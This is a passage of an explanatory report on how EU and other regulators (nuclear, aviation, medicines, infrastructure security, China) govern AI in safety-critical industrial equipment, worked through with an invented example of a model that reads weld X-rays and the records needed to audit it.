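Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer. A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can go on selling identical units without extra certification. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Suppliers to other customers therefore have a reason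 to leave an old design unchanged even when a better one is available.

The largest change for manufacturers is the move of the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For high-risk AI in machinery, little of the Act now applies beyond the classification rule, an option for real-world testing and the final provisions. The Act's fines, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the high-risk duties, do not apply. Member states set their own penalties under the Machinery Regulation.

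The Commission must fill the gap with *delegated acts*, detailed rules it adopts under powers from the Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the "relevant requirements" of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include documentation, logs, transparency and oversight, as well as the articles on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend this by two more, so the Commission would have to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the date.

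EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says in its analysis *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change aims to reorganise the duties without abolishing them, and that its practical effect will depend on the exact wording of the delegated acts. Industry welcomed the change, according to an assessment published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, while trade unions have contested it.

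The list of duties to carry over omits Article 26, so the Commission does not have to reproduce the deployer's duties to appoint competent overseers, keep logs and inform workers. On a literal reading, the literacy duty does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery either. Manufacturers must tell users whether a machine requires special training, and separate workplace laws require employers to train and protect their workers. Those laws may achieve much the same result, but they do not necessarily give an overseer the authority to override an AI system.

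Article 25 is also missing. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. A press manufacturer that buys a general-purpose vision model may therefore have to negotiate for the training and test records it needs for its own file. By contrast, a supplier that sells a finished safety component must itself comply with the Machinery Regulation.

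### What does the Machinery Regulation already require?

Some of the Machinery Regulation's rules address issues similar to those in the AI Act. In the risk assessment, the manufacturer must consider hazards that may arise as a machine's behaviour evolves as intended. The manufacturer also sets the limits of each safety function, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot could learn a faster route between two conveyors but could not raise the speed limit that protects people nearby.

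Further rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space and be able to record data on safety-related decisions. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why, in a form operators can understand. This last requirement comes closer to explainability than the AI Act does, although an explanation of a robot's next movement may be much simpler than one of how its neural network chose it.

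The regulation's ergonomic principles also include avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The Commission will have to reconcile this with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people be able to monitor a system properly. A manufacturer could comply with both by giving the operator clear alarms and a stop control. Asking someone to watch a nearly faultless camera for eight hours would formally satisfy Article 14 but conflict with the ergonomic principle.

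The manufacturer's technical file must contain the risk assessment, drawings and test results. Where sensor data control safety-related operations, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities, limits, data, development and testing. This description is much less detailed than the one required by Annex IV of the AI Act. Authorities can demand the source code or programming logic of safety software if they need it to check compliance. The European Union defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, and the weights of a neural network do not fit that definition. An inspector with only the code might learn how the program loads and runs the model, but little about how the model recognises a hand, for example.

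The two laws also set different periods for keeping records:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act technical documentation | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| AI Act automatic logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | 6 months |
| Machinery technical file | Manufacturer | 10 years after the machine goes on the market |
| Log of interventions and safety software versions | The rule concerns the machine's design and names no keeper | 5 years after each upload |
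| Data on safety-related decisions in self-evolving systems | The rule concerns the machine's design and names no keeper | 1 year after collection |

The Machinery Regulation requires the last two records only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It does not give an injured worker or another manufacturer access to them. The retention periods are also short for investigating rare failures. If a dangerous pattern takes three years to emerge, an inspector can still find out which software version was running, but the records of early decisions may be gone.

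A company that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after its sale legally becomes its manufacturer and must assess it again. The definition includes digital changes that the original manufacturer did not plan, but only if they create or increase a risk and make certain new protective measures necessary. For example, if a factory retrains a safety camera on pictures of bare hands and the camera becomes worse at recognising gloves, the risk has increased. The factory becomes the manufacturer only if the machine now also needs such a measure, for example an extra guard that involves altering its safety control system.

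### Who checks a machine that learns?

Most manufacturers assess their own machines. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Products in Part A always need a notified body, which may examine a sample design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check a single machine. Part A includes safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". When a manufacturer builds such a system into its own machine, the notified body has to assess only that system.

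Part B includes certain metal presses, devices that detect people, and logic units for safety functions. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves if they have followed harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise, they need a notified body for Part B as well. A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

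Nobody has settled whether "self-evolving" covers "learned" AI, the kind most industrial systems use, which does not change after training. Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification services, argues that it probably does, because the behaviour of such models comes from learning and carries similar uncertainties. The regulation's wording gives some support to the opposite reading, since it refers to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour after it goes on the market, which does not fit a model that no longer changes.

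Official guidance has not resolved this. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions among the experts drafting the Commission's guide. In November, the expert group endorsed four chapters, including one on software logs and protection against tampering. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article by the machinery-safety software company IBF Solutions, reported that the drafters had still not agreed on the AI text. The Commission's guide will not be legally binding in any case, so a court could adopt either reading.

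### What covers a machine until August 2028?

The Machinery Directive covers new machines until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. From that date, the Regulation's rules on control systems, software logs and notified bodies apply to AI, whether or not the Commission has adopted the delegated acts. Waiting for those acts creates no gap compared with the AI Act, because that Act's duties for products would not have applied before August 2028 anyway.

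The AI Act leaves much open, including what an industrial log should contain, so manufacturers depend on standards that are still in draft. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. Its draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. Another draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus also instructs the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and a product law together.

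Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, the Omnibus lets a machinery manufacturer use those listed under the AI Act, and its high-risk AI is then presumed to comply. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation yet dealt with AI. If no suitable standard is available under either law, the manufacturer has to justify its own solution. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and to take account of the state of science and technology, partly to reduce their liability.

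Older machinery standards alone will not cover all the new requirements, such as those on AI. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record a review of about 670 of these standards. The Commission plans to attach restrictions to those that do not cover the new requirements. Certificates issued under the old directive remain valid until they expire, but the manufacturer may need a supplementary certificate for AI, cybersecurity or both if a new requirement applies.

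### When is AI a safety component?

Whether AI in a product is high-risk often depends on whether it counts as a "safety component". Under the amended AI Act, a component qualifies either if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The Machinery Regulation uses the term more narrowly, for a part that is sold separately, is intended for a safety function and would endanger people if it failed.

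According to Recital 7 of the Omnibus, the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The recital describes a safety function as a purpose that the provider determines, and excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. Read alone, the recital might suggest that a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by calling its product an optimiser.

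A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), contains much the same exclusions as the recital, but Article 6(1b) overrides them for any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to contradict them, so the provider's description does not determine whether a system is a safety component. A program that reduces a furnace's gas consumption is an optimiser, but it would still be a safety component if a malfunction could cause an explosion.

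The text is less clear about indirect danger, such as that from the AI controller in the earlier example, which makes a pressure valve act more often. If the controller fails, the valve will normally prevent an accident, and it is unclear from the definition whether to judge the failure with the valve in place or without it. The controller also raises the risk while working as intended, which a test based on failure could miss. A sensible risk assessment would include the extra demands on the valve, but the controller might still not count as high-risk.

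### One camera, three jobs

Suppose a supplier trains a camera model to recognise shapes and surface flaws, then fixes its weights. A factory first uses it to stop a hand-loaded metal press when a hand enters the danger area, which is a safety function. If the model counts as self-evolving, the camera falls under Part A and a notified body must assess it.

If it does not, the camera still falls into Part B as a device that detects people. The manufacturer could then assess it alone only by following standards that are specific to that kind of product and cover all the relevant requirements. Such standards were not yet available for AI in August 2026, so for now the disputed definition makes little difference to who checks the camera. The definition could matter more for the camera's records, because the duty to record safety-related decisions applies only to self-evolving systems with varying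 autonomy. From August 2028, the delegated acts should add logging duties for high-risk systems.

The factory also uses the model to grade the finish of decorative panels. A mistake may annoy a customer or waste a panel, but nobody gets hurt. This is quality control unrelated to safety, so the high-risk duties do not apply. If the panels were highly stressed machine parts, a scratch could start a crack, so grading their finish would be related to safety.

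Finally, the model inspects welds on new pressure vessels. If it misses a crack, a vessel may burst months later. The quality-control exclusion cannot cover this use, and the wording of Article 6(1b) seems to make the system a safety component. However, Article 6(1) applies only to a safety component *of a product* that needs outside assessment. The camera stays in the factory when the vessel leaves, so it is hard to call the camera a component of the vessel. It may be part of an inspection machine, but an ordinary inspection machine does not need assessment by a notified body.

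The weld camera may therefore fall outside the high-risk duties, even though its errors could kill people. The Pressure Equipment Directive still applies to the vessel. It requires suitably qualified personnel to carry out non-destructive tests on permanent joints, and for the more hazardous categories of equipment, a recognised outside organisation must approve those personnel. The directive does not set the AI Act's requirements for training data, model documentation or logs.

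If the manufacturer instead mounts the camera permanently on a vessel, where it shuts off the supply when a weld begins to open, the camera is a safety component of pressure equipment, which remains in Section A. If the vessel needs outside assessment, the AI Act will apply directly from 2 August 2028. The plant that uses the vessel will then have to appoint competent overseers under Article 26, a duty that the factory with the press camera will not have under the AI Act.

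## What do aviation, nuclear, medicines and security authorities require?

The AI Act gives companies a list of duties. Some other regulators set a goal and make companies prove they have met it. Medicines inspectors have proposed keeping certain kinds of model out of critical work, and security agencies mostly give advice. These differences are easiest to see when each approach is applied to the same system. A model that reads X-ray films of welds is a good example because Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has already studied a proposal for one.

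### A model that reads weld X-rays

A bad weld in a nuclear plant can leak radioactive material. Radiographers therefore examine X-ray films for pores, wormholes (long gas cavities) and places where the metal did not fuse. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a plan for AI to read the films first. It draws on work by Rolls-Royce Submarines and by the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. One model would look for defects, and another would classify them as acceptable or "actionable". A radiographer would then review every film with an actionable defect, but only a sample of the films the AI had cleared. The estimated benefit is about £20 million for a typical new power station.

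The developers want at least a 90% chance of detecting an actionable defect, shown with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. The method used earlier for failure-free hours applies here. A model that detects exactly 90% of defects has a 4.7% chance of finding 29 out of 29, so a test on 29 defects with no misses would be enough. A test designed to allow one miss would need 46 defects. Ordinary testing can therefore show whether a model meets this target, unlike the extreme failure rates discussed earlier.

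Suitable films are hard to find because nuclear welds rarely have defects. Developers may need films from other industries or artificial images, and ONR wants them to decide early whether such data are appropriate. The developers also trained and tested their models only on images of defects, so the tests could not measure how often the models would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

The review procedure matters as much as the model. Suppose 1,000 films include 20 with actionable defects. A model that just meets the target will miss two of them on average. If it raises no false alarms, those two will be among 982 cleared films, and a radiographer who checks 5% of the cleared films has about a one in ten chance of seeing at least one of them. Reviewing the flagged films cannot find the missed defects and can even make detection worse. If the radiographer wrongly dismisses one in ten of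 the real defects that the model flags, the two together will catch only 81% of the defects.

Under the plan, a missed defect would cause a leak only if several independent layers of protection all failed. Someone still has to decide whether the plan is good enough, and authorities differ on who decides and what evidence the decision requires.

### Nuclear power in Britain: the operator makes the case

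British nuclear law mostly states what an operator must achieve and leaves the method open. The operator must reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking a further precaution unless the cost and trouble would be grossly out of proportion to the risk removed. It uses a safety case to argue that it has done this. No special rule forbids AI, but the operator should compare AI with the alternatives over the system's whole life. For the weld reader, the comparison would include the errors that radiographers make today.

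ONR explored how this might work through a *regulatory sandbox*, in which regulators and companies examine a new technology together before anyone applies for approval. The government-funded project ran for seven months, until March 2026. In online and in-person workshops, participants drafted part of a mock safety case for each use, based on three claims: that the requirements are well enough defined, that the system meets them at the start, and that it will continue to meet them. They then discussed what evidence each claim would need and whether a company could obtain it.

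Claims about future performance are harder to support for AI than for most equipment. New X-ray equipment, for example, could change the images enough to make the model less accurate. ONR recommends a method for judging which changes matter, to avoid a full new validation after every change. It would also require a new assessment before a company moved a model to a different application, even one with a similar purpose.

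The sandbox's other subject was radioactive waste. In one application, a camera films drops of sludge, and a model estimates the sludge's stiffness from their changing shape. The model then advises the operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target is to characterise at least two drops correctly in every set of three. Sellafield, which runs Britain's largest nuclear waste site, says the possible saving is £100 million to £500 million.

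In another application, a model visually identifies particular waste items, and a conventional gamma detector then checks their radioactivity. The present manual process has sent no items to the wrong category, and the aim is to work faster without introducing errors. The model currently detects about 80% of the items. That may be acceptable if the detector catches the errors, but ONR describes the detector as checking the items that the AI has *identified*, so an operator would have to explain what happens to the other 20%.

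ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why these proposals would be incompatible with the existing rules. The finding is based on limited information and is not a formal regulatory position. An independent team would assess any real application.

ONR also concluded that a goal-setting regime can accommodate AI better than a rules-based one, where laws and standards take time to update. That is plausible, given the delays to the AI Act's standards. But ONR was assessing its own regime in a project meant to speed up the use of AI, and none of the proposals went through a real licensing decision. A regime that lets companies choose their own methods also depends heavily on those companies understanding the technology, and the sandbox exposed a weakness here. An operator remains legally accountable for AI that it buys, so it must be able to judge what a supplier offers, but ONR reports that such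 skills are scarce in the nuclear industry. Suppliers may also withhold evidence to protect their intellectual property.

### Shared principles, but no shared approval

In their 2024 principles, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort AI by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. They would allow the most flexibility where both are low.

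They suggest that companies start from existing standards. For example, no standard specifically covers AI that advises staff in a reactor control room, but standards exist for control rooms and for safety software. An operator that wants to use such AI should work out which parts of those standards apply, identify the gaps and deal with the remaining risks by other means.

The regulators also accept that an imperfect system may be worth using. They give the example of a robot used with a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. The robot might damage the box, but that risk may be negligible compared with the benefit of reducing workers' radiation dose.

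More controversially, the paper states that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. This is too sweeping if it means that nobody can measure an error rate, because the weld reader's test on 29 defects measures detection, provided that those defects resemble the ones in service. The statement is more convincing as a warning about unfamiliar inputs, since the test gives little information about kinds of defect it did not include. This is a serious obstacle for a safety function that needs a SIL.

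The three regulators say their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval in one country would not guarantee approval in another.

### Can anyone vouch for the AI itself?

ONR also commissioned research from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, nobody can currently show that an AI component is as reliable as conventional software.

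AI weakens both kinds of evidence that Britain's nuclear industry normally relies on for computer-based safety systems. The first is "production excellence", which means that the developers followed good practice throughout. Good practice for AI is still unsettled, and following it is less useful because developers cannot trace a model's behaviour back to design decisions and remove faults stage by stage. The second is independent assessment. Outside assessors can do little with a trained model except test it, and if it handles two images correctly, they still cannot safely assume that it will do the same with a similar, untested one.

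Machine-learning models are harder to retest after an update than ordinary software. Engineers who fix a bug in ordinary software can often show that the rest of the program is unaffected, but retraining a model to recognise one kind of defect may change its answers on any film, so much of the testing has to be repeated. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to justify a model that keeps learning in service, because someone would have to show that every possible change was safe.

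Adelard therefore advises companies to justify the whole system around the AI, including its people and conventional equipment. A company can argue that:

- nothing the AI does can create a hazard
- the AI could create a hazard, but other equipment or a person will prevent it
- the AI could create a hazard, but it prevents greater ones.

A company can use different arguments for different hazards. The makers of the weld reader could point to the plant's other layers of protection, and might argue that the AI catches defects a tired radiographer would miss.

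Even an AI system that cannot cause harm needs some justification. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe if conventional equipment kept its output within the same limits. To meet the ALARP test, the company still has to show that AI is better than a simpler alternative.

Adelard also grades AI by autonomy, and its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the relative risk of each level. AI at the "information" level supplies facts that people interpret, and AI at the "advice" level suggests actions that a person must actively accept. The *Route Map* rates both as low risk, but adds that advice could still be very risky if it misled operators about a critical decision. It rates "limited control", where AI can take simple actions within set limits while someone supervises, as medium risk, and "full autonomy", where AI plans complex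 sequences of actions, as high risk.

The weld reader fits two levels. When it flags a defect, it is giving advice, because a radiographer decides what to do. When it clears a film, usually nobody reviews the decision, which is closer to limited control. A company that described the whole system as "advisory" would understate its independence in clearing films, where a mistake could be dangerous.

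The *Route Map* also rates failures by how easily people or equipment would detect them. A failure that is hard to detect but has only a minor effect on safety functions gets the same "medium" rating as an obvious failure with a significant effect. The weld reader does poorly on this criterion because a missed defect may give no sign until the weld leaks.

Adelard recommends starting with uses that have little effect on safety, such as predicting maintenance, and moving gradually to more critical ones. This is sensible, but ONR cautions that lessons from one application may be of limited use in another where people depend more on the AI. Progress has been slow. Adelard first drew up its route map in 2021, yet in March 2026 it judged that the nuclear industry was still early in Phase 1, the research stage, which it expects to take one to two years.

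ONR is somewhat more hopeful. In the sandbox report, it acknowledges that researchers have not found suitable ways to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but it sees signs that a well-designed system around the AI could be safe enough in some applications. Adelard and ONR agree on the main point, that the evidence has to come largely from the rest of the system.

### Aviation: more evidence where people check less

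The EU's aviation safety agency also starts from how people and AI divide the work. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels:

| EASA level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to obtain information or make a decision |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
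| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

The AI Act's duties can reach aircraft only through aviation law, and EASA is still drafting the rules. In November 2025, the agency published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to EASA, the proposal should create a framework that can later cover other areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build this framework into the rules for each area.

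The agency also issues concept papers, which give companies early guidance. The second edition, at 283 pages, covered levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third edition, Proposed Issue 03, for comment until 12 August. It adds level 3, where the user may be far away or absent. It also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and representations. Concept papers and proposed amendments are not binding, but manufacturers can use them to find out what evidence the agency is likely to want.

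That evidence is much the same as what a safety case contains. EASA asks what the system is for, what its limits are, how the developers chose and labelled the data, and how the company will notice if performance declines. It also asks whether people can realistically perform their assigned role in abnormal as well as normal conditions, and does not consider it enough just to place a human "in the loop".

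EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved aviation company may need no *qualification*, or formal approval, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified outputs, it suggests that the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

Suppose an aircraft engine manufacturer wanted to use the weld reader. If radiographers still read every film themselves, the tool might need no qualification, but it would save little work. Under the sampling plan, radiographers would not verify most of the cleared films, so the manufacturer would have to qualify the tool. Even a review of every film might not count as independent if the radiographers already knew the AI's answer, because it could influence them.

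This is a good principle because it ties the amount of evidence to how much people rely on the machine. But a company can avoid the cost of qualification by promising checks that its staff have no time to do properly, so the rule works only if inspectors look at how staff do the checks in practice.

The American FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" from "learning" AI. The agency prefers to work within existing aviation requirements and to proceed in small steps, gaining experience with lower-risk uses before it accepts AI in more critical ones. It also wants engineers to treat AI as a tool and avoid describing it as a person, so that responsibility stays with people. The weld reader would fit this approach fairly well because it is "learned" AI, which its developers fix after training. The manufacturer would still have to show that the new inspection method was adequate under the existing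 rules for its parts. The FAA's approach offers more continuity than EASA's proposals but gives applicants less detail about what evidence an AI system needs.

### Medicines: some models stay out of critical work

Medicine factories in the EU follow good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft of a new Annex 22 on AI, which was open for consultation until that October. The draft covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

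The draft's most distinctive requirement is that models used in critical applications be static, so they do not learn in service, and deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. It excludes generative AI and LLMs from these applications. Manufacturers could use generative AI for less critical tasks if qualified staff made sure its outputs were suitable.

In a medicine factory, a camera system that checks glass vials for cracks or particles is a close equivalent of the weld reader. A fixed image classifier would normally meet the requirement for model type. The manufacturer would then have to define the intended use and show that the model performs at least as well as the process it replaces. It would also have to keep the test data separate from the training data, because a model can score well on images it has already seen and still do badly on new ones.

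Under the draft, the system should also record which features of an image led to a rejection, so that staff can check whether the model reacted to a crack or merely to a reflection. It should record the model's confidence too, and report the result as "undecided" if that confidence is too low. Adding this category to the weld reader would send uncertain films to a radiographer, which would probably be a better use of the radiographer's time than checking a purely random sample. It would not catch defects that the model confidently missed.

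Like EASA's approach, the draft allows a company to test a model less thoroughly if a person checks its output. The company would then have to keep records of that person's decisions and monitor their performance, as it would for any other manual process. This partly fills a gap in the AI Act, which does not require companies to measure how many errors overseers actually catch.

The ban on adaptive models is easy to defend, given Adelard's conclusion about systems that keep learning. The requirement for determinism is less well justified. Repeatable outputs make testing and investigations much easier, but a deterministic model can make the same mistake on every vial. Engineers can configure some language models to give repeatable answers without making them more accurate. A better reason to exclude language models from critical work is that they accept too wide a range of inputs for anyone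 to test thoroughly.

### Infrastructure: advice from security agencies

CISA and its partners wrote their December 2025 guidance for organisations that run power, water and other critical infrastructure. It is voluntary. An operator does not have to submit evidence to anyone, and no agency approves the AI system.

The agencies are most cautious about active control, in which AI changes what the equipment does. They want people to remain responsible for safety and to take part in important decisions. They recommend sending the data an AI system needs out of the plant's network, so that the AI does not need permanent access to that network. Operators should log the system's inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour, and have a fallback that keeps the plant running safely if the AI fails or staff have to switch it off.

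For the weld reader, the main concern would be tampering. The system does not control any machinery, but an attacker who altered the films or the model could hide a defect. The company would need to know where the model came from and who can change it. ONR's sandbox reached a similar conclusion and describes AI supply chain security as a continuing obligation. As a fallback, the company would need to keep enough trained radiographers to read the films without AI. That could become difficult after they had spent several years reading only a small share of the films.

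The agencies' advice helps companies that want to act responsibly, but it gives negligent companies no reason to change unless a regulator, customer or insurer requires them to follow it.

### China: promotion first, with safety under general laws

China's main policy documents on industrial AI are largely about spreading its use. In January 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and seven other government bodies issued a plan for "AI plus manufacturing". Its targets for 2027 include 100 high-quality industrial data sets and 500 typical applications for others to copy.

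China's best-known AI rules do little to regulate a factory's internal systems. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, not to organisations that only use the technology themselves. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks and closer safety supervision, but does not set technical duties for manufacturers like those in the AI Act. The non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, includes a principle on preventing loss of control.

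A Chinese manufacturer using the weld reader would therefore have to rely mainly on laws that are not about AI, such as those on workplace safety and on pressure vessels and other "special equipment". These laws can set strict requirements for the finished weld, and they make the company responsible for it, but they give less guidance on AI-specific questions, such as which training data to keep. Targets for the number of applications also reward officials for adoption, regardless of how good the evidence for each system is.

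### Four regulatory designs compared

| Design | What counts as proof | What happens to the weld reader |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised duties (AI Act) | Documents, tests and design features that match the list | May fall outside the high-risk duties altogether |
| Goal with a safety case (British nuclear law) | An argument that the whole system reduces risk as far as reasonably practicable | Possible if the operator can justify the model, the sampling and the other protection |
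| Limits on model type (draft Annex 22) | A permitted kind of model, plus tests against the process it replaces | A fixed, repeatable model could go forward to testing |
| Voluntary guidance (CISA and its partners) | None that the company must submit | The company decides |

EASA combines two of these designs. Its proposed specifications resemble itemised duties, but its approach to tools is closer to a safety case, because the evidence it asks for depends on how the company uses a tool's output.

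Itemised duties are the easiest to inspect and make it clear to a small supplier what to do. They fail when a company supplies every document but the system is still unsafe, or when a dangerous system falls outside the legal definition, as the weld camera may under the AI Act.

A safety case can deal with this problem because it starts from the hazard, but the company that writes the case wants it to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers it should have revealed. Many of those involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades. A company that has used an AI system for years without an accident could easily make the same assumption.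 Regulators need enough expertise to challenge a safety case, which is hard to find when AI specialists are scarce.

Limits on model type are quick to apply and hard to dispute, and they prevent some systems from entering service before anyone knows how to test them. But model type is only loosely related to safety, so these limits can exclude a safer model and admit a less safe one. They also need revision as the technology changes. Their effect depends on what counts as "critical", and a manufacturer has a reason to describe a use as non-critical if that is the only way to keep its preferred model.

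Guidance can appear much sooner than a law and can cover several countries at once. It fails when companies ignore it, and outsiders may not find out until after an accident.

The chance of catching the weld reader's mistakes depends heavily on how many of its cleared films a person checks. Suppose the model deteriorates until it misses half of the 20 defects in a batch of 1,000 films. A radiographer who checks 5% of the cleared films and recognises every defect in them would still have only a 40% chance of finding any of the ten missed defects. A British nuclear operator would have to justify that 5% in its safety case. Under EASA's approach, a manufacturer would have to compensate for checking so few films by qualifying the tool. Under voluntary guidance, a company could choose 5% because it lacked the staff to check more.

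## What has to be recorded so that an AI system can be traced and audited?

Suppose a weld leaks a year after an AI system cleared its X-ray film. The model may never have been good enough to find that kind of defect, the film may have been unlike anything in the tests, or someone may have changed the equipment since. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and an investigator can tell them apart only if the company kept records that link to one another.

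The table lists the links in order, with invented entries for an AI model that reads X-rays of welds. In this example, a camera photographs each film on a light box, and the model reads the digital image.

| Step | Example record |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | H4: the model clears a film that shows a defect, nobody reviews the film, and the weld leaks |
| Requirement | R12, from H4: find at least 90% of each type of actionable defect, shown with 95% confidence |
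| Operational design domain | Steel welds 10–40 mm thick, camera A, stated ranges of brightness, contrast and blur |
| Data requirements | Every defect type at every thickness; two radiographers agree on each label |
| Dataset version and provenance | Dataset 3.1: 6,200 images, each linked to its film, plant, camera and label history |
| Training configuration | Run 88 on dataset 3.1: code version, settings and random starting values |
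| Independent test set | 87 defects from films outside dataset 3.1, 29 of each type, none missed |
| Model version | Model 1.4, from run 88, with a digital fingerprint of its file |
| Deployment approval | Model 1.4 with camera A only; radiographers review 5% of cleared films; signed by a named engineer |
| Run-time log | Film, image, camera, model version, score, decision and any response from a radiographer |
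| Change record | What changed, who approved it and which tests they repeated |

### How the records depend on each other

Engineers start with the hazard because it determines what the model has to do well. Adelard notes that working this out is harder than for ordinary software because AI developers rarely specify the behaviour they expect. Average accuracy is a poor substitute for that specification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car that reads a road sign correctly but misjudges the sign's position. If the sign applies only to traffic leaving a motorway, the car might brake hard on the main carriageway. Similarly, if four in five weld defects are pores, a model could find 90% of all defects while missing half of the others. The requirement in the table therefore sets a target for each defect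 type, which triples the number of test defects from 29 to 87.

The *operational design domain* is the stated conditions under which a system should work. EASA wants the developer to define it in more detail for the AI component than for the whole system, including sensor characteristics such as contrast and blur. The component's limits can be narrower than the system's. For example, a plant may weld steel 60 mm thick but use the model only to read films of steel up to 40 mm thick.

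EASA does not prescribe a method for defining these limits. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) devised a tabular format in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* and tried it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables of precalculated advice. The format produced more detailed limits than earlier attempts for the same use. But Werner and colleagues accept that their method meets only some of EASA's objectives and cannot support a complete safety argument by itself.

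The domain determines what data the developer needs, so if it allows blurred images, the data must include some. EASA asks developers to be able to trace each dataset through every intermediate version back to its sources, and to repeat each processing step. This traceability matters most when engineers clean the data, because the "outliers" they delete may be the rare defects. EASA also warns about errors that arise when developers and operators use different cameras.

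Training twice on the same data can produce different models, partly because training usually starts from random numbers. The developer therefore has to record those numbers as well as the software and settings. Engineers often shrink or convert the trained model to suit the plant's computer, which can change its answers, so EASA wants them to test it again afterwards. The version record should identify the file that runs in the plant. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, would reveal a change to even one weight.

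Test films must not overlap with the training data. If a model fails the test and its developers improve it by studying the defects it missed, those films no longer provide independent evidence, and the developers may need new ones.

Theory cannot yet replace a good test set. EASA cites a formula that limits how much worse a model will perform in service than on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap G satisfies

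G < √[(d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of training images and d measures the complexity of the type of model. Suppose d is 1,000, which is modest for an image-recognition network. To be 95% sure that the gap is below five percentage points, the developer would need more than 3.5 million training images. With a separate test set, a standard statistical result called Hoeffding's inequality needs only about 600 images, however complex the model is, to ensure that the test does not flatter it by more than five points. Both calculations assume that the images in service come from the same conditions.

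Once the system is running, EASA wants a log detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident, along with the user's interactions with the system. It also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain. For welds, the company would have to keep the log much longer than the AI Act's minimum of six months, because a leak may take years to appear.

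### Reconstructing a missed defect

In this invented case, the log shows that model 1.4 gave the film of the leaking weld a defect score of 0.31 in March, using an image from camera B. The model only flags scores above 0.40, so it cleared the film. The film was not in the radiographers' 5% sample.

The deployment approval covers only camera A, and nobody repeated any tests when camera B replaced it. According to the change record, the supplier had stopped making camera A in February, and the purchasing department accepted camera B as equivalent because it had a higher resolution.

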